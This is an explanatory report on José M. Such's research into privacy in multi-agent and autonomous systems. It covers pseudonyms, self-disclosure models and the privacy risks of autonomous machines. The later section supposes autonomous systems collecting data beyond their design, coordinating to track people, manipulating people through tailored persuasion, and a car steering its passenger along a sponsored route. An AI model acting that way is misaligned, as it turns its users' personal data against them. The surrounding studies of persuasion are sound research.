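# José M. Such's research on privacy in multi-agent and autonomous systems

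## Personal data in multi-agent systems and the 2014 survey

José M. Such is a computer scientist whose early research dealt with a practical problem. A program that acts for someone needs a good deal of information about that person, and it shares some of that information with programs that act for other people. Such completed a doctorate at the Universitat Politècnica de València in 2011, went to Lancaster University in 2012 and was at King's College London by 2017. According to INGENIO's staff profile *José Miguel Such Aparisi*, Such is now back in Valencia as a research professor at the institute.

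In this field, an *agent* is a program that acts with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*. For example, an agent that buys wine learns what its principal likes and will pay, then finds merchants, asks for offers and accepts one. The merchants have agents too, and together these programs form a *multi-agent system*, in which several agents, often with different principals, exchange messages and cooperate or compete. The shopping agent needs personal data such as its principal's tastes, budget and address, and each message it sends reveals a little more about its principal to a merchant's agent.

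Researchers had worked on parts of this problem since at least the late 1990s. In *A survey of privacy in multi-agent systems*, Such, Espinosa and García-Fornes (2013) organized this work and complained that most people who built such systems seldom considered privacy. *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published the survey online in May 2013 and in print in 2014.

### What can happen to the data

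The survey organises its material using a scheme from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who sorted threats to privacy by what someone does with the information. Suppose the wine buyer's agent, A, sends a merchant's agent, B, a request that reveals something about the buyer. Storing that information is *collection*, whether B does it or an eavesdropper does. B might then compare the request with last month's and infer that the buyer will pay nearly any price for a dry Portuguese white, which is *processing*. If B passes the data or the inference to agent C, which A never dealt with, that is *dissemination*. A has the most control over the information before it is collected and hardly any by the time it reaches C.

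Some of the resulting harms are commercial. A merchant who knows how badly a customer wants something can charge that customer more than others pay. In 2000 Amazon charged different customers different prices for the same DVDs; when the story came out, the company described it as a simple price test and stopped. Companies also sort customers into groups and treat them accordingly, so a person can lose access to a service because of a profile that is partial or wrong. Data can also leak at A, without B's involvement, if someone who sells or hires out agents builds them to report on the people they serve.

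From this Such and colleagues conclude that agents endanger privacy, because they carry detailed profiles of their principals into dealings with strangers, but can also protect it. The idea had already appeared in a 1999 Dutch report, which they cite, subtitled *Turning a Privacy Threat into a Privacy Protector*, and Such returned to it in 2017 for autonomous systems in general. They argue that agents can help because privacy needs constant adjustment. Alan Westin, an early theorist of privacy, described people as constantly balancing a desire for privacy against a desire to communicate. Some refuse nearly every disclosure, some trade data for a benefit and some don't care. A fixed setting handles this poorly, whereas an agent that takes its principal's attitude into account can decide case by case.

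Lee and Stamp's agent, an early system covered in the survey, fetched a website's machine-readable privacy policy, compared it with its principal's preferences and raised a warning if the two did not match. But a website can publish one policy and follow another. Such and colleagues make the same objection to every policy-matching scheme they review, because the schemes check the stated policy before any data is sent and nobody checks afterwards whether the recipient followed it.

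### Data minimisation

Encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers but not from B, which has to read the message to answer it. Once A has decided to tell B something, most of the work in the survey relies on *data minimisation* to limit how much B can infer from it.

Such and colleagues use the phrase to mean that the data an agent discloses should stay as unlinkable as possible, a more specific sense than the usual one of disclosing less data. *Unlinkability* is always relative to an observer. Two purchases are unlinkable for a merchant if the merchant can't tell, with enough confidence, whether the same customer made both. The merchant may then have many accurate records without having a profile of any customer.

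A message is anonymous when an observer can't pick its sender out of the group of agents that might have sent it, called the *anonymity set*. If fifty agents are equally likely to have sent a request, a guess has a one in fifty chance of being right. If the observer can rule out forty-nine of them, the sender has no anonymity, whatever name the message carried. The survey includes an example from Jade, a software platform on which agents run and exchange messages. Jade houses agents in containers, which send messages out for them. One anonymity scheme for Jade disguised the agents' routes but left the containers visible, so an observer could follow a message from container to container. The fewer agents a container held, the easier it was to tie the message to one of them.

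The most common tool for unlinkability is the *pseudonym*, an identifier other than the person's real name. Its protection depends on how long and how widely someone uses it. An American social security number is technically a pseudonym, but people use one for life and in all sorts of dealings, so records from unrelated places can be combined, and a single link to the real name exposes them all. An agent can instead take a new pseudonym for each transaction, as the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1985. This amounts to anonymity unless the transactions themselves contain something that connects them. There are sensible compromises between these extremes, such as using one pseudonym to buy wine and another to buy books. A principal may even want to be recognisable, to keep friends on a social network or to earn a regular customer's discount.

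### The cheat who comes back under a new name

Buyers choose among merchants they have never met largely by reputation, which depends on merchants keeping the same name over time. Such, Espinosa and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identities as a Foundation for Trust and Reputation*, start from two well-known ways to exploit a system where new names are easy to create. In whitewashing, a seller takes payment, fails to deliver, collects bad ratings, then closes the account and opens another with a clean record. In a Sybil attack, a seller offers the same goods through several accounts at once, which raises the odds that a buyer picks one of them. Ordinary identity checks don't help, because a buyer can be certain that it is talking to the holder of the account "seller1" without knowing that the same agent also holds "seller2".

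The four authors (the other two were García-Fornes and Vicent Botti) traced both tricks to participants' inability to tell whether two partial identities belong to the same participant. They define a *partial identity* as a set of attribute values that singles out one participant in a given context, such as a username with a role and a location. The wine buyer wanted this unlinkability because it keeps a merchant from profiling a customer, but it also keeps customers from recognising a fraud. A platform that grants it to everybody, or to nobody, therefore fails one side of the market. Compulsory real names would end whitewashing but sacrifice everyone's privacy.

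Their solution offers two kinds of pseudonym. An agent can hold only one *permanent* pseudonym in a given system but any number of *regular* ones. Both kinds can gather a reputation, but only the permanent kind guarantees that its holder has not dropped an earlier account or opened a second one. Permanent pseudonyms are optional, but sellers have a reason to use them because a careful buyer will give weight to a seller's reputation only if it is attached to a permanent pseudonym. A buyer who pays in advance and needs no reputation can use a new regular pseudonym for every purchase.

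Such and colleagues rely on *identity providers*, organisations that take no part in the marketplace, to enforce the limit of one permanent pseudonym. The principal proves their real identity to the provider of permanent pseudonyms. In the prototype, they did this with a digital certificate from the Spanish electronic identity card or from the national mint. The provider records who holds which pseudonym and issues the same one again if the same person returns. It can also confirm single facts, such as that the principal is over eighteen, without revealing the date of birth. The agent gets regular pseudonyms from other providers by showing them either the real identity or just the permanent pseudonym. If an agent commits fraud, a court can order the providers to trace its pseudonyms back to the principal's name.

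In *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, Such describes several simpler ways to discourage whitewashing. An entry fee makes a fresh start expensive, but a fee high enough to deter cheats may also deter honest newcomers. Another method counts real-world trust relationships, on the assumption that a cheat can create many accounts but form few of these relationships. This fails in an open market where the principals don't know each other. The identity-provider scheme avoids both drawbacks but needs an infrastructure of trusted providers, which Such thinks is reasonable on the internet but unrealistic in, for example, a network of small sensors.

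### The Magentix2 tests

*Magentix2* describes how Such, García-Fornes and colleagues built the scheme into a working agent platform of that name and tested it on a simulated wine market. Each wine had a colour, body, flavour, sweetness and country. Ten buyer agents had fixed tastes (the first wanted wines that were light and delicate, or dry and Portuguese), and each made 100 purchases from a single seller. A purchase took between one and ten rounds of offers. The seller recorded each refused wine as a dislike and each purchased wine as a like, then trained a classifier on these records to predict what the buyer would accept. The researchers varied how often a buyer changed its regular pseudonym, from never to every purchase. They ran everything 100 times and used three learning algorithms.

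The more often buyers changed pseudonyms, the less accurate the seller's predictions became, and the results were much the same for all three algorithms. Accuracy began to fall faster only after about 90 changes, when buyers had spread 100 purchases across 91 pseudonyms, or barely more than one purchase per pseudonym on average. Privacy therefore improved most sharply when buyers used almost every pseudonym only once, and a person who changes pseudonyms occasionally would probably gain much less.

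Even that result depends on the experiment's assumption of anonymous payment and delivery, because a repeated card number or address would immediately connect the purchases. The paper also describes no attempt by the seller to link pseudonyms by taste. According to a footnote in the 2011 paper, partial identities with similar enough attributes may reveal their common owner, and a buyer with a marked preference for delicate Portuguese white wines looks easy to link in this way.

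A second test measured how much time the changes added. One buyer made 100 purchases from one seller, with the buyer, the seller and the platform's services running on three desktop computers. The total time rose linearly with the number of changes, so each change added the same amount of time and an agent could calculate the delay in advance. Such and colleagues call the overhead bearable. They ran their own identity provider on the local network, though, and a distant commercial provider might well be slower.

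The third test asked whether existing methods of computing trust would work with permanent pseudonyms. Three buyers, each using a different method, rated one seller over 100 interactions. The seller's performance was random, and the rule for satisfactory service implies a success rate of about 68%. All three trust scores tracked the seller's behaviour similarly. The test shows little beyond compatibility, because the seller never tried to return under a new name. Resistance to whitewashing depends on the provider refusing to issue a second permanent pseudonym.

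Privacy therefore depends heavily on the identity providers. On earlier platforms, such as AgentScape and the first Magentix, the platform kept the list linking pseudonyms to real identities, so the company that ran the marketplace could consult it. Magentix2 moves the list to outside providers. It can't abolish the list, because a court may need it, and Such and colleagues admit that the platform, or an agent on it, could collude with a provider to connect a pseudonym with a real identity. As a partial remedy, they suggest that agents spread their pseudonyms over several providers, so that one dishonest provider is less likely to be able to trace them. An agent that shows a provider only its permanent pseudonym hides its real name from that provider, but collusion could still link its regular pseudonyms to one another, which is enough to rebuild a profile.

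The platform also left the agent's designer or principal to decide when to change pseudonyms. The survey therefore proposes a "pseudonym changer" agent that would weigh the risk of keeping a pseudonym against what its owner would lose by dropping it. It cites *Strategic Pseudonym Change in Agent-Based E-Commerce*, by Such, Serrano and colleagues, as a first step. After moving to Lancaster, Such developed a method that changes pseudonyms automatically according to the principal's attitude to privacy.

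### Onward sharing

All of this concerns what B collects and can infer. *Enhancing privacy in Multi-agent Systems* (Such, 2012), a summary of Such's doctoral thesis, leaves dissemination to future work. The survey describes it as a very hard problem in open systems, where agents from anywhere can join. Once B has the data, A has usually lost control of it and can almost never tell whether B passes it on. A central monitor that read all messages would detect this, but would threaten privacy more than B does.

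Agent A can look for indirect signs that agent B has shared its personal data. In a method by Sierra and Debenham, after telling B that it likes pink, A watches for messages related to pink. If C, a stranger, offers A pink dresses, A lowers its trust in B. But if C knows about the preference and never acts on it, A cannot detect the disclosure this way.

The other approach is to set rules for who may pass on what. The survey draws on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's view that a flow of personal information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. Those norms depend on the setting, the roles of sender and receiver, and whom the information is about. Barth and colleagues turned the idea into formal logic that a program can reason with. In their medical example, a doctor's agent may send a medical fact to another agent only if that agent has the role of patient and is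 the subject of the fact. Ordinary role-based access control can express only the first condition, that patients may receive medical data, so it would let any patient read any other patient's file. The framework doesn't provide enforcement, since it assumes a closed system in which every agent obeys the rules.

Krupa and Vercouter dropped that assumption. Their rules require agents to pass on only what the context allows and to sign each transfer, so that the data carries a record of the agents responsible for passing it on. Agents must also send nothing to known violators, delete anything received from them, and tell other agents about each violation. Those agents can then stop trusting the violator, which would eventually be excluded.

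This approach depends on a witness, so collusion defeats it. If two agents agree to swap what they know, no law-abiding agent sees the message. In a worse variant, an agent that Krupa and Vercouter call a "journalist" accepts the blame for publishing forbidden information and conceals its source. The other agents punish the journalist, who may be paid for this, while the original leaker keeps a clean record. Agents can also falsely report violations to ruin a rival. Such and colleagues list both collusion and false reports as open problems.

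The survey illustrates the difficulty with an example about location. Agent A considers whether to tell B where its principal is, estimates that the benefit is too small for the loss of privacy, and refuses. In a separate exchange, A estimates that the benefit of telling C is large enough, and does so. C knows B and passes the location on. B now has the location, even though each of A's decisions was sound by its own estimates. Every disclosure model in the survey, including one that Such had published with other colleagues in 2012, evaluates each exchange as if the recipient would keep the data to itself. Such and his co-authors want agents to take the risk of onward sharing into account before they disclose data, wherever they know that risk. Agents will often not know it, because onward sharing is hard to detect.

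Three more of the survey's open challenges matter for Such's later work. One is that some disclosures concern a group of people. A photograph, for example, may show several people with different wishes about who sees it. Software can't simply merge their preferences when they conflict, so the survey suggests having the agents negotiate.

Most of the models also assume that an agent knows how sensitive each fact is to its principal. People won't fill in a form with a value for every fact and every possible recipient, so the agent would have to learn these values, and the survey suggests starting from an experiment by Huberman and colleagues. They asked people how much they would want to be paid for revealing their weight. People above the average weight asked for much more than those below it. The effect was weaker for age. The sensitivity of a person's weight therefore depends on what the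 weight is and how the person compares with the group that will hear it, so an agent couldn't look up a single value for "weight".

The last is inference. An American who gives out a driving licence number also reveals that they are at least sixteen, even if they have told their agent to keep their age private. Only a few of the decision models in the survey took account of what a recipient could work out from a disclosure, and those did so very simply.

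## How an agent decides what to disclose

A pseudonym limits what B can connect, but agent A still has to decide what to tell B. Researchers usually used one of two rules for this, and neither covers the case where people tell each other things simply to get to know each other.

One rule is to match privacy policies, as Lee and Stamp's agent did. Agent A sends the data only if agent B's stated policy fits the preferences of A's principal. Some versions allow bargaining. In a protocol by Crépin and colleagues, described in Such and colleagues' survey, A can propose changes to an unacceptable policy, and B either accepts them or gives up the transaction. Such and colleagues pointed out that nobody then checks what B does with the data. Tentori and colleagues added a broker to check that the agents' messages complied with both policies, but the broker sees all the information they exchange.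 Policy matching also identifies only which disclosures are acceptable, and doesn't help A choose among them.

The other rule subtracts privacy loss from benefit. Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, developed a version for web search that they had first presented in 2008. Their search engine looks for the set of attributes S that maximises U(S) − λC(S). The utility U is how much the attributes reduce uncertainty about which page the searcher wants. The privacy loss C combines how easily the attributes identify the searcher with how sensitive they are, and λ sets how heavily it weighs against utility. Each extra attribute tends to help the search less and identify the person more than the one before, so it often makes sense to stop adding attributes at some point. In the search logs of 9,523 volunteers, a small amount of personal information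 produced most of the benefit.

The utility rule works only if somebody can estimate U. Such, Espinosa and colleagues (2012), in *Self-disclosure Decision Making based on Intimacy and Privacy*, object that the benefit of a disclosure is often unknown in advance. A person may tell a close friend how they voted without expecting any benefit, and may never get one. Some researchers had replaced utility with trust, but they attached a payoff to each level of trust, so their rule was effectively the same. The utility rule also treats each disclosure separately, whereas one person's disclosure prompts a disclosure in return, which prompts another. Psychologists call this *disclosure reciprocity*.

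Such wrote the paper with Espinosa, García-Fornes and Carles Sierra, whose work on detecting leaks appeared in the survey. They had social networks in mind, particularly decentralised ones where people keep their data on their own devices and an agent could help decide who sees it.

### Intimacy and privacy loss in bits

In their model, A keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each attribute. It keeps one set of distributions for its own principal, one for what it knows about B, and one for what it thinks B knows about A's principal. A needs the last set to estimate how much a message would reveal, because it can't directly observe what B knows. Even A's information about its own principal can be uncertain, since a preference may hold only most of the time.

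A first assumes that B knows nothing, so in B's picture every value is equally likely. When A discloses an attribute, it replaces that part of B's picture with the distribution it sent. It then updates any other attributes that B could infer, based on how often the values occur together among agents A knows about. This is a simple way to handle the driving-licence problem, in which disclosing one fact reveals another.

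A treats incoming claims more cautiously. It calculates B's reliability, from 0 to 1, by comparing what B has claimed with what A has observed of B, for example by giving B a task that B claimed to be able to do. If B's reliability is 0.5 and B answers a definite "yes" to a question on which A had even odds, A's estimate of "yes" rises to 75%. A ignores any claim that would leave it less certain than before, so a true claim made with little certainty may not correct a false belief that A holds confidently.

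To measure uncertainty, the model uses Shannon entropy:

H(P) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over the possible values v. Entropy is 1 bit for a yes/no question with even odds, about 3.32 bits for ten equally likely values, and zero when the answer is certain. A message's information gain is the fall in entropy that it causes, averaged over all N attributes. If Qᵢ is B's picture of attribute i before the message and Qᵢ′ is the picture afterwards, then

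Gain = (1/N) Σ [H(Qᵢ) − H(Qᵢ′)]

*Intimacy* is the gain from everything A has told B plus the gain from everything B has told A. A estimates both gains itself, so A and B can arrive at different figures for the same relationship.

Entropy wouldn't work as a measure of privacy, because it shows how certain B is and not whether B is right. For that the model uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between B's picture Q and the truth P:

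D(Q‖P) = Σ q(v) log₂ [q(v) / p(v)]

For each value, this takes the logarithm of the ratio between B's probability and the true one, then averages the results using B's probabilities as weights. It is zero when B's picture is exactly right, and large when B gives weight to values that are in fact very unlikely. *Privacy loss* is the fall in this divergence, with each attribute weighted by its sensitivity wᵢ, a number from 0 to 1:

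Loss = Σ wᵢ [D(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ) − D(Qᵢ′‖Pᵢ)]

A lie can therefore cost A no privacy even though it makes B more certain.

A chooses the message with the largest gain minus loss. The gain counts only what B learns, although A wants to increase intimacy, which also depends on what A learns. Such and colleagues rely on reciprocity to account for this. If B reciprocates each disclosure, the message that tells B the most should also lead B to reveal the most in return. Sensitivity appears only in the loss, because A knows how sensitive a fact is to its own principal but not how sensitive B will consider it.

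An example invented for this report shows the arithmetic. Suppose A's principal chooses dry wine over sweet nine times in ten, and votes for the same party nine times in ten. The true distribution for each attribute is then (0.9, 0.1). B starts with (0.5, 0.5) for each and can't infer one attribute from the other. Disclosing either attribute lowers B's entropy on it from 1 bit to 0.469, which is a gain of 0.266 bits when averaged over the two attributes. In both cases the divergence falls from 0.737 to zero. If the sensitivity is 0.2 for the wine and 0.9 for the vote, the losses are 0.147 and 0.663.

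| Disclosure | Gain | Loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.266 | 0.147 | 0.118 |
| Vote | 0.266 | 0.663 | −0.398 |

A discloses the taste in wine.

### When to stop

In the next round only the vote is left, with a score of −0.398. Despite its negative score, it is now the best disclosure available, because the formula only ranks disclosures against each other and doesn't include silence as an option with a score of zero. Refusals come from two separate limits, based on Westin's three attitudes to privacy. Westin called people who refuse nearly everything *fundamentalists*, those who trade data for a benefit *pragmatists*, and the rest *unconcerned*.

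For each partner, a pragmatist agent tracks the information it has received minus the information it has given. If this balance falls below a reciprocity threshold, the agent can stop disclosing to that partner. With a threshold of −1, it tolerates having given one bit more than it has received.

A fundamentalist agent has the same threshold and a cap on its total privacy loss to each partner. It stops when any remaining disclosure would push the total over the cap. In the wine example, a cap of 0.5 bits would allow the first disclosure but block the second, which would bring the total loss to 0.810 bits. Either limit can vary with intimacy, so that an agent can disclose more to a close friend than to an acquaintance.

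### What happened in the simulation

Such and colleagues simulated ten unconcerned agents, ten pragmatists and ten fundamentalists, along with thirty target agents. Each agent had ten attributes with ten possible values. In each round an agent picked a target and could disclose one attribute to it, so 300 rounds were enough for an agent to disclose every attribute to every target. The threshold was −1 and the cap was 2 bits. They ran each experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

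When all the targets were honest and always reciprocated, pragmatists reached the same intimacy as unconcerned agents but lost much less privacy for most of the experiment. Unconcerned agents had lost ten times as much privacy as pragmatists at 16 rounds, five times as much at 60, and twice as much at 180. From about 270 rounds onward, the two groups had lost about the same amount. Fundamentalists lost the least privacy but ended up with less intimacy.

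The gap closed because pragmatists first disclosed the facts that lost them little privacy and then, since their partners kept reciprocating, disclosed the more sensitive ones too. With honest partners, the rule mostly delays the loss of privacy. It prevents some of that loss only if the relationship ends early, as many do.

The reciprocity threshold matters more when some partners are dishonest. In a second set of experiments, malicious targets ignored half the disclosures they received and answered the rest with false claims. After 150 rounds, pragmatists had gained more intimacy than unconcerned agents when 1 to 28 of the 30 targets were malicious, because they moved on to partners who reciprocated honestly. They also lost much less privacy. Their loss rose slowly until about 25 targets were malicious, because they made more disclosures while searching for honest partners. It then fell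 as they gave up on most of the targets.

At 300 rounds, though, unconcerned agents had more intimacy than pragmatists even with a single malicious target. By then they had told everything to everybody, including liars. The measure counts what A tells B as intimacy whether or not B gives anything honest in return, so an agent that keeps disclosing its principal's secrets to someone who is only collecting them scores higher than one that stops.

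The experiments with noise support the same conclusion. In the main experiments, agents could observe each other's attributes perfectly. Adding random errors to these observations raised measured intimacy, because agents failed to notice that the replies they got were unreliable. Small errors (a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 on each probability) made little difference to agents' behavior. At 0.5, pragmatists could no longer tell good partners from bad and gained intimacy just as unconcerned agents did. They still lost much less privacy than unconcerned agents, since they could choose to disclose a fact that reveals little without knowing whether their partner was honest.

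The results held when each agent had its own sensitivities, and when there were more agents or more attributes. But the baseline agents ignore privacy altogether, so any rule that starts with less sensitive facts should beat them early on. A tougher test would have included an agent that simply disclosed its least sensitive attribute first and stopped when its partner stopped. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the information theory contributes.

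### Two oddities in the formulas

The formulas suggest that gain may contribute less than it seems to, because gain is averaged over all attributes while loss is summed. If the agent in the wine example had ten attributes instead of two, the gain from mentioning the wine would drop from 0.266 to 0.053 bits, and the loss would still be 0.147. The score would turn negative just because the profile contained more facts. A would still disclose something, since the rule only ranks disclosures, but loss would increasingly decide the ranking as attributes were added. The simulation used ten attributes, so the pragmatists were probably close to choosing the disclosure with the smallest loss each time.

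The second problem arises when a fact is certain. Suppose A's principal is definitely over eighteen, so the true distribution is (1, 0), and B considers both values equally likely. The divergence is infinite because B gives half its weight to a value whose true probability is zero. Telling B the truth reduces the divergence to zero, so the privacy loss is infinite for any sensitivity above zero. A fundamentalist would never disclose the fact, however trivial, and a pragmatist would disclose it last. Names, birth dates and addresses are all facts of this kind. The simulation used randomly generated distributions, which presumably avoided the problem by giving every value some probability. Reversing the order of the two distributions would make the loss in this example 1 bit before weighting, which seems much more reasonable.

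### Would it work for people?

No people took part in the experiments, so evidence on whether the model fits human relationships has to come from other studies. People do reciprocate disclosure. In *From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013), students discussed tips for surviving college with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner supported two of the tips with either personal material, such as a parents' divorce, or something bland. The 79 students in the analysis disclosed more often after the personal version, both face to face and in online chat.

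But the students matched how intimate a disclosure seemed more strictly than how much their partner disclosed, which is what the model counts. In the wine example, both disclosures have a gain of 0.266 bits, so the model predicts the same return for each, although most people would respond differently to hearing about someone's vote than about their taste in wine. A pragmatist agent always offers the least sensitive fact, so it may get only small talk back. Such and colleagues acknowledged that the model lacked sensitivity to the receiver and left it for future work.

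Intimacy also involves more than information. In *Intimacy as an interpersonal process*, Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998) asked people to record their conversations in diaries. Disclosure affected intimacy partly through how responsive the other person seemed, and in one of the two studies, disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. The model does not include perceived responsiveness or distinguish emotional from factual disclosures.

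A more recent experiment suggests that reciprocity also depends on relevance. In *Disclosure decisions*, Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026) had a fictional company ask 1,276 people 18 personal questions. People answered 93.3% of them when the company first explained why it wanted each answer, and 92.0% when it offered nothing. When it offered an unrelated fact about itself, they answered 90.9%, no better than when it offered nothing. A company's remarks are a poor substitute for a friend's confidences, but the result is still evidence against assuming that sharing any information is likely to prompt disclosure in return.

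The model also needs a number for how sensitive each attribute is, and the simulation drew these at random. Krause and Horvitz instead used a survey distributed within Microsoft, which received 1,451 responses. People rated how sensitive various attributes were and said how much better a search engine would have to be before they would share them. The most sensitive attribute was whether the person was at work when searching, which a designer might not have guessed. The question about search improvement gave Krause and Horvitz a basis for weighing utility against sensitivity, using a weight λ. The 2012 model has no equivalent weight and subtracts one quantity of bits from the other.

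Such and colleagues suggest using polls of privacy attitudes like Westin's to set the two limits, but this looks doubtful. Westin's later surveys sorted people by three questions: whether consumers have lost control of their data, whether businesses handle it properly, and whether the law protects it well enough. People who gave the worried answer to all three were classed as fundamentalists, those who gave it to none as unconcerned, and the rest as pragmatists. In *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000*, Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014) put these questions to 884 people and later asked what they would do in situations such as being offered $1,000 and free genetic testing for the rights to all their medical records. The categories did not significantly predict the answers in any of the 20 scenarios, or for any of the 74 outcomes that the researchers added to them, and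 on average explained about 2% of the variation. The study measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, but an agent that set its limits this way would probably misjudge its principal often.

A smaller problem is that the threshold of −5, which Such and colleagues propose for a pragmatist who is close to being unconcerned, had no effect in their main simulation. An agent could give a partner at most 3.32 bits, so its balance could never fall to −5. That would explain why pragmatists with this setting gained exactly as much intimacy as unconcerned agents.

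The assumption that agents can check each other's claims is harder to repair. If A can observe B's true attributes whenever it likes, B has little privacy left. Such and colleagues concede in the survey that some attributes can't be verified, such as how someone voted in an electronic election, although they think most can, at least indirectly, as when purchases reveal tastes. The example that motivated the model was also a friend's vote, so in that case A couldn't tell whether the friend's reply was true.

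The survey leaves open how to combine this rule with the older ones. Suppose B has received A's disclosures and given nothing back, and now offers A something valuable for one more fact. A would refuse under the reciprocity threshold but might accept under the utility rule.

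## Autonomous systems as a threat to privacy and as its protector

The pseudonym scheme and the disclosure model both assume that agent A acts in its principal's interests and that any danger comes from agent B. In *Privacy and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Such considered what A itself might do. The seven-page paper makes its argument without experiments and covers self-driving cars, drones, robots and phone assistants, many of which also record people who never chose to use them.

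Such complains that earlier studies, apparently including the survey, started from one narrow idea of privacy, although several are in use. Security engineers tend to mean confidentiality, where only authorised people can read the data. Much privacy law relies on notice and choice, where a company says what it will collect and people accept or refuse. The psychologist Irwin Altman saw privacy as boundary regulation, in which people keep adjusting what they reveal to each other as their relationships change. The fourth idea is contextual integrity, which the survey already used.

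Whether a car protects privacy can depend on which of these ideas is applied. Suppose the owner accepts a notice, the car sends its routes to the manufacturer over an encrypted connection, and the manufacturer sells them to an insurer. Confidentiality is intact, so a designer who checked only the encryption would find nothing wrong, and the owner formally had a choice. But people who share a destination to get home may not expect an insurer to learn it, and a passenger never saw the notice.

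The paper adds *information management*, or how a system stores and looks after its data, to the survey's three activities of collection, processing and dissemination. Poor security lets attackers in. People can also suffer *exclusion*, which means having no say over the data a system holds about them, even if it is wrong. Such's example is an automated taxi that refuses someone a ride because it has mistaken them for a customer who didn't pay.

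### What autonomy adds

Such never defines "autonomous" or separates the problems that depend on autonomy from those that any large database can have, like leaked data or mixed-up customer records. Still, some of the paper's examples clearly go beyond an ordinary database.

One risk is that an autonomous system may start collecting data that its designers never planned for. Such mentions this in only one sentence, although it would undermine many of the usual protections. A privacy notice lists what the company expects to collect, and a designer who minimises data collection decides in advance what the system needs. If a delivery drone learned that recording faces helped it find the right customer, neither the notice nor the design would cover the recordings.

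Cars and drones can also follow people. Jaguar had developed a way for a car to recognise its owner by face and gait, and Such points out that cars could use the same technique on passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. The result would be "a potential legion of little brothers" that move around more than security cameras and are present in more places. A human pilot can also follow someone with a drone, so this threat comes mostly from cameras that move, but autonomy adds to it by removing the cost of the pilot.

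Wrong inferences become more harmful when a system acts on them immediately. If an autonomous taxi drives off because of one, the customer may have nobody to complain to. Acting on correct information can also do harm, as when a healthcare robot gives priority to patients with healthier habits.

Finally, autonomous systems could coordinate. Such imagines several of them identifying a person, combining their data about that person and delivering advertisements wherever the person goes. This resembles the problem of onward sharing described in the survey, except that the systems exchanging the data also work together.

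The company that makes the system is a threat as well. When someone asks Siri or Alexa a question, the device sends it to the company's servers for an answer. Encryption can't hide the question from the company that answers it, and pseudonyms don't help either, because they hide the user from other agents but not from the company running the user's own agent. Such asks whether a self-driving car might one day take its passenger home by a sponsored route, past shops likely to interest them, instead of by the fastest one. The passenger's own agent would then be using their personal data for someone else's benefit.

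### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Such also conjectured that the more a system knows about us, especially when we are unaware of it, the better it can tailor its persuasion and the easier we are to manipulate. The paper offers no evidence for this. Researchers have since tested the conjecture by giving personal data to some chatbots and not to others.

In the largest test, personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked to chatbots that tried to change their minds on a political issue. Some chatbots received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others used training methods that also drew on nine facts, such as age and party. On average, personal data moved opinions by an extra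 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence, which requires no personal data, added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive.

A smaller study gives Such less support than it first seemed to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who had no such facts, GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. Without them it raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily have been chance. Because of a calculation error, the paper reported a significant difference between GPT-4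 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The *Author Correction* (2026) puts the advantage from personal data at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, which is compatible with both a large benefit and none.

Tailoring can also backfire. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to judge a flood-protection budget for a fictional city, first on expert advice and then after talking to an assistant that argued against the experts. Every assistant had the same arguments, but some explained them using the person's work, studies or hobbies. This tailoring reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when its tone was neutral, but not when its tone was warm. Tailoring made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had approved the budget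 later rejected it. But the assistant told people that it was drawing on their background, whereas Such was most worried about knowledge that people don't realise a system has.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case. The researchers had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot, which secretly received their heart-rate and pupil data in one of the first two conversations. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all four conversations, including two held after the researchers had revealed the sensing, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data.

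Only the chatbot with the data had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions might explain some of the effect. In a pilot test, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost every comparison when the chatbot had both the data and an instruction to use it, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. This suggests that the data mattered, though it doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. With 24 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

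Giving a chatbot personal data did not make its users more gullible in *Tailored to you*, a study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026). For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had a memory of earlier conversations, a profile from a survey, or neither. In a test after the last session, people with a personalised chatbot accepted impossible suggestions from it no more often than those without. All three groups became more willing to take the chatbot's advice over the five days, but the number of personal disclosures per conversation rose faster with the chatbot that had a memory. If that result holds up, memory may help a system collect personal data more than it helps the system persuade people.

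So a few facts about a person seem to add little to a chatbot's ability to persuade them. Such had much richer profiles in mind, including inferences that people haven't made about themselves, and none of these experiments tested profiles like that. A system also may not need to persuade anyone. The car on the sponsored route, for example, can use personal data by choosing where to drive.

### Remedies and the paternalism objection

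Such calls a system *privacy-respecting* if its designers built it not to violate people's privacy. The main approach is *privacy by design*, building in protection from the start. He takes eight strategies from a 2014 European report: minimise the data, hide it, separate it, aggregate it, inform people, give them control, enforce a policy and demonstrate compliance. Some of these fit autonomous systems badly. For example, a system has to reason about its data, but Such notes that methods for computing on encrypted data allowed only limited operations. Secure hardware that processes the data in a protected area might be an alternative.

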